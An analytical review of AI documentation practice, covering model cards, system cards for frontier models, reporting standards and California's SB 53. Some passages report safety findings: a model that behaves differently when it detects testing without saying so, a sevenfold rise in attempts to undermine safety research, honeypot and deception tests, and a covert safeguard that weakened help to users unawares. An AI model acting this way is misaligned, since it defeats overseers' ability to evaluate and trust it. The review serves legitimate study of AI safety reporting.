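Company accounts describe how the process is supposed to run. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on daily practice. It reviews 161 studies of people working on AI in industry, dating from 2019 to August 2025. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies included a controlled experiment.

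Studies from before 2023 found that documentation of ethical and social risks was often missing, and that employers seldom rewarded anyone for writing it. In one field study, a team had kept poor notes on how it chose its model's inputs and measures of success, and colleagues then struggled to interpret the test results or explain the model's outputs.

More recent studies describe documentation as a routine activity, often with designated staff. Some companies keep internal databases of failures that users report, so that teams can see how a system behaves after release. In a few cases, good documentation for the continuing evaluation of models counts toward employees' performance targets. This gives employees a reason to do tedious work, but it can also encourage them to write long documents rather than useful ones.

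Standards still vary between teams, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the documentation. Models also change faster than the documents about them. If a team releases a new version every two weeks and takes three weeks to approve a card, each card will describe a version that has already been replaced. Some practitioners worry that documentation is becoming compliance paperwork.

The improvement since 2023 is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Most studies asked different people at different companies, and newer ones had more responsible AI specialists to recruit, who are more likely to have documentation in their job description. One researcher did interview the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They had come to see AI ethics as more important, but this change in attitude may not have led to better documents. The evidence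 is also mostly Western. About 80% of the studies had participants from the United States, and only nine had any from Asia.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They report many failures, which makes it less likely that they were flattering the industry.

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from the datasheet template about their own datasets. Deng and colleagues summarise the study as finding that existing documentation practice was piecemeal and narrow. The participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI, and they found it hard to anticipate what someone unfamiliar with the dataset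 would need to know. They wanted as much automation as possible.

This counts against the idea that good questions make people reflect, because these practitioners saw mostly a data management task even with the questions in front of them and a researcher in the room. The sample is small and from one company, so it can't show how common this reaction is, but it shows that the template's purpose is not obvious from its questions.

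Winecoff and Bogen looked for reasons why templates disappoint. Besides the 37 proposed templates, they analysed 22 papers with evidence on how people use such documents. Only eight of the 37 proposals had come with any evidence of this kind. The two researchers found four ways in which documentation is supposed to help: it can inform people about risks and suitable uses, help teams work together, prompt ethical deliberation and encourage good development practice. They also found four kinds of obstacle:

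- companies provide too little time and reward;
- the structure of an organisation keeps writers and readers apart;
- people may not recognise an ethical problem, or may lack the standing to act on it;
- the documents do not fit into the tools and routines people already use.

A better template could help with the last of these and perhaps with recognising problems, but it can do little for an engineer who sees a problem and has no authority to delay the launch. Microsoft's review process partly addresses this by bringing in people from outside the product team.

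Winecoff and Bogen chose papers for their relevance rather than collecting them all, and stopped when new ones added no new themes. Their list is therefore good evidence that these obstacles exist, but not of how common each one is. Deng and colleagues searched more systematically and also found problems with incentives, unclear responsibility and poor fit with daily work. The two reviews probably share some studies, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were fully independent.

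### Model cards in name only

Bhat and colleagues read the documents rather than relying on interviews, which depend on what people remember and choose to say. They collected 132 documents, of which 102 counted as model cards. Fifty of the model cards came from Hugging Face (a popular site for sharing models), 24 from GitHub and 28 from companies. The other 30 documents described models on GitHub without mentioning model cards, and served as a baseline.

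To score them, the researchers turned the nine sections of the original template into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the document explains when *not* to use the model. They had first tried to judge how well each topic was covered but could not agree with one another. Even the simpler questions took three rounds of testing. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

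kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa was 0.59 in the second round. The team then clarified the three most disputed questions and got 0.73 on those. One researcher then rated all the documents alone, so the results probably contain some individual misjudgements, though not enough to change the overall findings.

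Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information were missing from more than half of the documents. Only 32% covered unsuitable uses, and 35% discussed ethics or bias at all. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems, and fewer than 10% supported their discussion of those problems with measurements.

Calling a document a model card does little by itself to make it more complete, and the cards on Hugging Face show this most clearly. The site puts the heading "Model Card" above whatever description a developer uploads and does not check the contents. On average, these cards covered about as much as the documents in the baseline, whose authors had never mentioned model cards. Only one of the 50 cards discussed ethics or bias. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, even though the most popular had more than 22 million downloads a month.

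Companies and GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves mentioned ethics more often. If 35% is the share of all 132 documents, about 46 mentioned ethics. Only one of those was on Hugging Face, and the baseline documents rarely mentioned it, so most of the 52 cards from companies and GitHub must have done so. But at most 13 of the 132 documents described how anyone had handled an ethical problem, so few of these developers wrote anything specific.

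One company wrote only that it had "attempted to avoid bias" by leaving out demographic data. The rubric counts this as a yes, but the reasoning is bad because a model can infer someone's group from other data, and without demographic data it is hard to test whether the model treats groups differently.

Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images, gives specific answers. Nvidia gives the image size the model expects and warns that it may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dark scenes. Someone planning to use the model with a car park's night-time cameras would know to test it first.

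The rubric was also strict in that raters generally did not follow links. In 45 cases, the document linked to an academic paper without summarising it, and the paper may have contained some of the missing information. Bhat and colleagues reasonably reply that a model card is supposed to spare people from searching through papers. They also checked some of the papers and often did not find the information. The sample is from around 2022, so the percentages are not a guide to today's cards.

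### A tool that prompts the author

Bhat and colleagues concluded that developers treat documentation as an afterthought and need prompting while they build the model. The team made DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab. Data scientists use JupyterLab to write code, run it and take notes on one page called a notebook. DocML opens a panel beside the notebook that shows the sections of a model card, each with a short explanation and links to good examples. It also links parts of the card to the code they describe and warns the author about empty sections before exporting the card.

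The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had all shared at least one model before. They randomly assigned half to use DocML and told both groups about model cards beforehand. Each person received a notebook and a poor, incomplete model card with three planted errors where the card contradicted the code. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card to match.

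| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

Three participants addressed ethics. One described how the model might affect two groups of people, and the other two noted that it used race and ethnicity. But a technical fault kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task, so there are only two clear cases among the seven people who had the tool throughout.

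Even the full result could easily be luck. Suppose three of the 16 people would have written about ethics anyway. There are 560 ways to choose three people out of 16, and in 56 of them all three are in the DocML group. If the tool had no effect, random assignment would therefore produce this result one time in ten.

DocML did not help people find errors either. Both groups missed more than half of the errors, and the only DocML user who fixed two barely had access to DocML. A model card with a new ethics section can therefore still give the wrong settings for the model.

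DocML had a clearer effect on how people worked. Without it, most participants corrected the model card but left the old notes in the notebook, so the two no longer matched. Several also scrolled back and forth looking for the code a section described. DocML largely prevented the mismatch by keeping the card's text inside the notebook. Nearly everyone who had the tool used its links to find code. This would help when models are updated quickly, since the person changing the code can see which part of the card to revise.

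Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that an hour in a lab is a poor test of prompting. Both groups had just heard about model cards, and nobody had a deadline or a manager waiting for the model. A prompt might work better at work, where people have forgotten the template, or people might learn to click past it within a week. Finding out would require a trial lasting months in which only some teams have the tool.

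### Cards drafted by language models

A language model can go further than DocML and write the card itself. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), by Jiarui Liu and colleagues, describes CardGen, a system that searches the available material about a model for relevant passages, then has a language model write the answers from them. CardGen suits the many developers who have published a long paper and a one-line card. It could have filled some of the gaps in the 45 documents that only linked to a paper.

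Liu and colleagues assessed the drafts for qualities such as completeness, objectivity and faithfulness (whether the sources support what the draft says). Completeness and faithfulness can conflict. Suppose a card has 22 questions and the sources answer only 12 of them. A draft with only those 12 answers scores 55% for completeness and 100% for faithfulness. If the other ten answers are made up, the scores are reversed. The average is the same, although the second draft would mislead readers and the first would not.

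Evaluators should therefore assess a draft's completeness only if the draft is faithful. They should also give credit for a blank that the author has marked as unknown, because a reader can follow it up.

Another way to score a draft is to compare it with a card that a person wrote, but this works only if the human card is good. Judging by the 132 documents, a system that closely imitates human authors would learn to leave out unsuitable uses and write one vague sentence about bias. A yes-or-no rubric like the one Bhat and colleagues used is also unreliable for scoring these drafts. It worked tolerably on human authors, who tend to skip a section when they have nothing to write. A language model can produce a plausible paragraph for every section, so it could score 22 out of 22 when documenting a model it has no information about.

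Better scoring would still not supply facts that nobody recorded. Where the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild has "Unknown", a language model with the same sources could do no better. Winecoff and Bogen note that records of process are especially hard to recover, because nobody can work out from a finished system how annotators made their decisions or which reviews took place. If a team never tested its model on older people, the correct entry is that it did not. But a drafting system that finds no result in the files cannot tell whether the team skipped the test or saved the result elsewhere.

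Gebru and colleagues objected that automating datasheets removes the prompt to reflect, and that objection applies here too. A developer who receives three polished paragraphs on who could be harmed will find it easiest to approve them. Heger's participants wanted automation wherever possible, but largely to avoid tedious work. Much of a card is tedious, such as version numbers, dataset sizes and tables of error rates, and software can copy these from the code more reliably than a tired engineer can.

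The sections on intended use, possible harms and unsuitable uses are different because they record decisions that somebody has to make. A language model could still help by generating questions for the team. For example, if the team's stated uses include hiring but its tests did not cover older applicants, the model might flag the gap and leave the team to respond. This would be closer to what a good champion does at Microsoft. It would need the same kind of trial as DocML, but with more people and a count of how many teams changed their model as well as their card.

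## System cards: documenting frontier models at release

Companies usually publish a system card on or near the day they release a frontier model. The card describes what the model can do, what harm it might cause, how it behaved when testers tried to provoke it, and which safeguards the company added. The term "system card" used to mean something much more modest, but some cards now have more than 300 pages, compared with one or two for the original model card.

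### From Instagram's feed to GPT-4

Meta introduced the term "system card" in February 2022 with a prototype that explained how Instagram ranks a user's feed. The feed depends on many models, which predict things like whether someone will comment on a post, and on rules that filter and order the results. A model card for one of these models could not explain why a stranger's video appears above a friend's photos, so Meta described the whole product in words meant for ordinary users. In June 2023, it published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram.

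OpenAI used the name for a different kind of document. It published a shorter document on the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, then a system card of about 60 pages with GPT-4 in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts had looked for dangers such as advice on making weapons, and OpenAI compared the answers of an early version with those of the version it launched. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at doing so. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the make-up of its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

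Other developers now publish similar reports under various names, so readers can't rely on a document's title to find the test results. Google DeepMind puts full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards, according to its *Frontier safety* page. xAI calls its release report a model card. Meta has a "Safety & Preparedness Report" for its model Muse Spark, which *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines alongside other companies' system cards.

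### Three current cards

The table compares Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 June 2026 | 3 September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Length | 319 pages | At least 71 pages | At least 92 pages |
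| Arrangement | By type of test | By type of test | By type of danger |
| Outside testing | METR, UK AI Security Institute, Andon Labs and others | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | A separate heading under each of three misuse risks |

Anthropic's system card is 319 pages long, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page. The longest chapter, at 119 pages, covers alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend. The chapter on capabilities is 56 pages, the one on the company's formal risk thresholds is 42, and the one on model welfare (the model's own apparent preferences and wellbeing) is 34.

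The system card gives much less space to the topics of the older templates. Anthropic describes the training data and process in less than a page. It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay for crowd workers, but its paragraph on these workers omits their wages, number and countries, the sort of facts that belong in a datasheet. It refers readers to its usage policy for prohibited uses. The closest things to a disaggregated evaluation are a two-page section on a bias benchmark and about three pages of multilingual test results.

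About 14 pages of the alignment chapter examine whether the model behaved differently because it knew it was being tested. The 2018 templates didn't need to cover this problem, because a model such as a smile detector cannot tell a test from ordinary use. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often can, and that it doesn't always mention this in its written reasoning. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its good results overstate how safe it will be with customers.

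OpenAI's card has a similar focus. Its first 20 pages cover harmful requests, users under 18, attempts to get around the safety rules, health questions and factual errors. Most of the next 50 cover alignment and monitorability, or how well people can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. In one test, OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking problems along with a honeypot, a planted opportunity to do something forbidden, and checked whether the model declined that opportunity. Another test used a broken search tool to see whether the model would deceive the user.

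Google's report is easier to search. Its misuse sections cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and each has headings for threat models, the assessment against Google's thresholds, outside testing and conclusions. A threat model describes who might use the AI to cause harm, and how. These descriptions involve a lot of guesswork. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

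Fable and Mythos also show why a system card should describe the whole system and not only the model. They have identical model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Fable has additional filters that detect requests about subjects such as hacking. When a filter triggers, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 at hacking, while Mythos performs far better. A card that covered only the weights would greatly exaggerate what an ordinary customer can do, but one that covered only Fable would leave out what someone could do with stolen weights. Anthropic therefore chooses Fable or Mythos for each test and marks which one it used.

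These documents also change after publication. OpenAI's short *Safety Overview* describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparison that doesn't show how often the new model fails. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the full card's discussion of limitations, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. On 25 June, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in its executive summary from "low" to "very low", to match a later chapter. Both companies list their changes at the front, but anyone who quoted Anthropic's original summary has the wrong risk level.

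New models arrive quickly too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card, puts its length at more than 200 pages. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Even dedicated readers have started to skim. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) says he tried to skip whatever looked as expected. Skimming is a sensible way to read the eighth card of the year, but it relies on the developer to make anything surprising easy to notice.

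### From a test score to a release decision

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* gives a useful standard for system cards. An outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk.

Anthropic assesses biological and chemical weapons risk against two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. After human trials and automated tests, it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It therefore sold Fable with filters to everyone and offered Mythos only to a small number of vetted partners.

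The weak point in a system card is the step from its measurements to its claims. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from the November card. Teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought this would have been impossible without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 did. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below CB-2.

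Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but reasonably asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". A reader could not predict whether Anthropic would have decided differently if graders had estimated 30 days, or if one report had scored 5 for feasibility. Judgement is defensible here, since no single score captures the danger and a fixed number would invite developers to aim just below it. But a company that decides after seeing the results, while customers wait for the product, will obviously be tempted to raise the threshold a little. It could reduce that temptation by writing down beforehand a few combinations of results that would cross the threshold.

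OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the evaluations used to assess each of OpenAI's thresholds, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both of its new models, Astra and Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI launched both models the day it published the card.

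Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly identifies capability levels that call for additional mitigations. At all three companies, a worrying score mainly determines which filters a model is released with and which customers can use it. A model rated "Critical" on its card may already be on sale, though a reader might assume that the company had held it back.

### What outside testers contribute

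About 14 of the 319 pages in Anthropic's Fable 5 card describe work by outsiders, judging by its contents list. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI can work independently, examined the model's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's hacking ability, the strength of its cyber safeguards, its alignment and its monitorability. Andon Labs also tested the model's behaviour, and the security company Gray Swan supplied a test of how well the model resists prompt injection. Claude, which is not an outside reviewer, also wrote a two-page review of the alignment assessment.

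Before its chapter on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's card includes about four pages on work by outside groups. The UK institute tested alignment and monitorability, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive AI behaviour, tested alignment.

A few pages can still matter a lot if they contain results the developer would not have volunteered. The institute's tests of Mythos 5 produced one of the most unfavourable findings in Anthropic's card, a sharp rise in attempts to undermine safety research. Critics can also use outside estimates to challenge a company's conclusion. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds, citing a METR estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Whether a factor of 1.9 crosses the threshold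 is again a matter of judgement, but without METR the only estimate would have been Anthropic's.

The developer still controls access, and the version that outsiders test may not be the one that customers get. xAI explains in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) that it gave outside evaluators an early snapshot to test the model's refusals, while it generally reports results for the final version. If later training made the model refuse less, the outside test would have missed it. A card should therefore give the date and version for each outside test, how long the testers had, and whether they could publish without the company's approval. Readers can put much more trust in a test if the testers had a month rather than three days and were free to publish what they found.

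### Late and missing cards in 2025

None of this helps if the card arrives after people have started using the model. Three well-known models came out in 2025 without one.

| Model | Available from | First card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Google committed to publishing its models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses (Fortune, 2025). On 2 April 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested its new Gemini model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published a card. It told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

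The first card came sooner than that, but it was short. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* deferred the detailed technical report until after general availability. That report came out on 27 June, 94 days after the public could first use the model. The "experimental" label is a poor reason for the delay, because the company chooses the label and a dangerous answer is just as dangerous when it comes from a preview. If anything, users need a warning more with an experimental model, because its developer knows less about it.

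OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card. This explanation has some merit. The voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023 covered models more powerful than any then available, and OpenAI released a more capable model, o3, with a card two days after GPT-4.1. If o3 posed no unacceptable risk of helping someone build a weapon, GPT-4.1 probably didn't either. But developers building products on GPT-4.1 still needed to know where it failed, such as whether it gave bad medical advice, and providing that information was the original purpose of a model card.

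xAI offered less of an explanation for Grok 4. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the missing report in public, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had in fact tested for dangerous capabilities. He did not give the results. The company published a card six weeks after the launch.

Practice has improved since then, at least for flagship models. In November 2025, Google published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro along with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Google said the card contained more essential information than earlier cards, but Open Future still found its account of training data very brief. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 are dated the day each model launched. xAI now publishes cards too, though it still received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).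 Public criticism may have helped, but since January 2026 California has also required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so it is hard to know how much of the change is voluntary.

The meaning of "release" is still vague enough to allow delays. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's current model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". The safety report is dated October, and Google's public summary of its approach, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), followed on 13 October. The gap does no harm if nobody could use the model yet. But to prevent another case like Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commitment has to count its deadline from when the first members of the public get access, whatever the company calls that stage.

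### Counting the details in three reports

A card published on time can also lack the details that make its results meaningful. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria cover, for example, how many questions the test has, how graders marked the answers, how human experts scored, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. Some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to automatic ones, so no test has to meet all 28.

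For most tests, two of the three researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed any disagreements, occasionally voting, and sent the results to the companies for comment. The table counts partially satisfied criteria as met.

| Report | Test | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 (55%) |
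| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Highest count for any test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest count for any test | 5 of 19 (26%) |

OpenAI's results vary so much between tests that ranking the companies on a few percentage points would be a mistake. This variation does less to explain Google's count, which is low even for its best-documented test. Google included labelled confidence intervals for a virology test, which the other two companies did not, but it left out the human scores that they included. Taking the best example of each practice from any report, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied, including eight fully. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another's practices.

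The omissions can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests that the newer model was no more capable. But OpenAI had used an easier version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran its recommended version, which requires a model to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement in the knowledge the test was meant to track. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which was published after OpenAI's report, but it could have warned readers that the format might affect the comparison.

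Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how capable it was. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. Even so, a biosecurity official told that the model is about as good as an expert would reach a quite different conclusion from one told that it is slightly better than the last Gemini.

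In the Opus 4 report, Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example question. The questions could test textbook facts or detailed planning, and a high score would be much more alarming if they tested planning. The test is also so small that a later model could score ten points higher by luck. A model that answered 20 of the 33 questions correctly would score 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 75%.

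Every report failed the same seven criteria. No company gave an example question, fully described its elicitation (the methods testers use to get a model's best performance), or specified results that would have proved its conclusion wrong. Mowshowitz was still complaining about this last omission in November 2026.

The comparison covers only three reports and one kind of test, and the researchers picked companies that already disclosed more than most, so the industry average was presumably worse. McCaslin also helped to write STREAM, which came out after these reports, so the companies could not have used it as a guide. For readers of newer cards, the method is more useful than the totals because it replaces a vague impression of thoroughness with yes-or-no questions.

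### Simula's reading of the Fable 5 card

Good reporting of individual tests doesn't guarantee a fair summary. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how the card presents its findings. Researchers at this Norwegian institute, led by Michael Riegler, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed only the documents and did not test the models. (They describe both models as shut down under a US export control order, but Anthropic restored them on 1 July.)

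The researchers' most general finding is that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal tools, others on massive computing power or on settings that customers cannot use. The card supports this finding, since only vetted partners have access to Mythos 5 and most researchers could not repeat its tests even with the right software. Errors in the description can also prevent replication. In a correction on 25 June, Anthropic acknowledged that it had described a grading change for one benchmark, BenchCAD, that was not yet in place when it ran the tests. For 16 days, anyone who followed the description would have graded the answers differently from Anthropic and could not have known why the scores didn't match.

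The more serious charge is that Anthropic placed declines in safety under reassuring headlines. Simula gives three examples, and they hold up unevenly.

- **Safety research.** The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's executive summary omits this and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. The ratio alone does not show how common the problem is. But a sevenfold increase from a government tester belongs in a summary, if only with an explanation of why it matters less than it seems.
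- **Prompt injection.** Simula reports that the model and its safeguards became less effective at blocking these attacks. In its summary, Anthropic places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, which makes it worse than one recent model and better than another. It also reports the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's summary mentions neither fact, so on this point it is at least as selective as the card.
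- **Self-harm.** Anthropic's summary openly mentions "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, so it did not hide them. They do come after a sentence saying that the models perform similarly to earlier ones, and before an assurance that new instructions on claude.ai, the company's chat service, largely dealt with the problem. A business that builds its own app on the model writes its own instructions and would not automatically get that fix.

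Simula also criticises a covert safeguard described in the card's original version. A passage from that version, which a reader copied into Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, describes measures to limit Claude's effectiveness for people developing rival frontier models. Unlike the other safeguards, these would "not be visible to the user". An engineer could have received deliberately weakened help and blamed her own code. On 11 June, two days after publication, Anthropic replaced these measures with a safeguard that switches to an Opus model, and rewrote the description. Simula's criticism is therefore accurate only for the first version. Anthropic made the change before the shutdown that Simula describes, so it was not a response to this analysis.

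Simula also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and similar reproducibility problems at OpenAI and Google. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either rival about how its models compare with competitors and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. As with OpenAI's child-safety classifier, critics can find more problems when a company publishes more detail.

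### What companies withhold for security

Companies have a good reason to withhold some results. If a report identified the step in making a pathogen where a model helps most, an attacker could also learn from it which model to use and what to ask. Specialists call this an information hazard. They also worry about attention hazards, in which publicity gives people an idea they might not otherwise have had.

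The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes sorting the details of biology tests into three reporting tiers.

| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, sample task, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted researchers, government agencies, other developers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, ways of enhancing the model's performance |
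| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government or others who need to act | Exploitable weaknesses, biology training data, private test sets |

The tier can depend on the result. For instance, a developer would normally publish the names of the models it tested, but not if one of them had an exploitable flaw that significantly increased the risk. It could share details of a flaw more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

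This is sensible security practice, but it means that the public learns least about the most dangerous findings. It also lets a company leave out embarrassing findings on security grounds, since outsiders cannot tell why a detail was omitted. The forum notes that some experts favour a partial remedy, which is to expect more openness when a company claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Publishing the evidence for such a claim carries less risk if the claim is true, and readers have more need to check it. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 is one such claim, and Anthropic itself says the judgement was not clear-cut.

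The tiers are most useful for testing the excuse for withholding details. The forum puts an example question in Tier 1, with any dangerous words removed, along with the study's limitations and full results on public benchmarks. Two months later, Anthropic gave no example from its 33 questions, even though its own industry body considered one safe to publish. Omitting details about elicitation is easier to defend. The forum placed them in Tier 2 because its experts could not agree, though many of them wanted the information made public. Attackers gain nothing from learning how many questions a test had, how often two graders agreed, or how wide the confidence interval was.

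A developer that withholds dangerous details for security reasons can still satisfy the relevant STREAM criterion by having a third party attest to them. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could read the full threat model and the private questions, then confirm in a signed paragraph that the test measures what the developer claims.

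## What laws and standards require to be documented

The first templates, proposed by researchers, were voluntary. Laws now require documentation from the largest developers and, in Europe, from many smaller ones. These laws differ mainly in who receives the information. Suppose a Dutch firm builds a recruitment tool on an American company's language model. A job applicant can read only what the American company has to publish. The Dutch firm is entitled to more, such as instructions for connecting the model to its own software. The EU's AI Office can request details that neither the applicant nor the firm will see, such as how much computing power was used to train the model.

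### What the public can read

California's SB 53 is the law that bears most directly on system cards. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires them to publish a transparency report no later than the moment they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give:

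- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, its languages and its types of output;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their own safety frameworks. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

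The table compares the items that bear most on safety with Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| SB 53 item | Anthropic's card |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on use | A pointer to the company's usage policy |
| Catastrophic risk assessments | A 42-page chapter on the company's risk thresholds |
| Results | For example, Mythos 5 treated as reaching the threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, but not the one for new weapons |
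| Role of outside evaluators | About 14 pages, covering METR, the UK AI Security Institute and others |
| Other steps under the framework | Filters on Fable; Mythos only for vetted partners |

The card passes easily, but a much less detailed one would too. A company could write that it had assessed its model for biological and cyber risks, that the model crossed no threshold, that one outside group tested it for a week, and that a safety committee approved the release. Those four statements would arguably satisfy the part of SB 53 that applies only to large developers. The law doesn't specify the details that Reed and colleagues looked for in release reports, such as the number of questions in a test or the scores of human experts.

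The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control. The definition excludes a chatbot that gives slightly wrong medical advice to a million people or works badly for older users. Most of the documentation that the original model card was meant to provide is therefore still voluntary.

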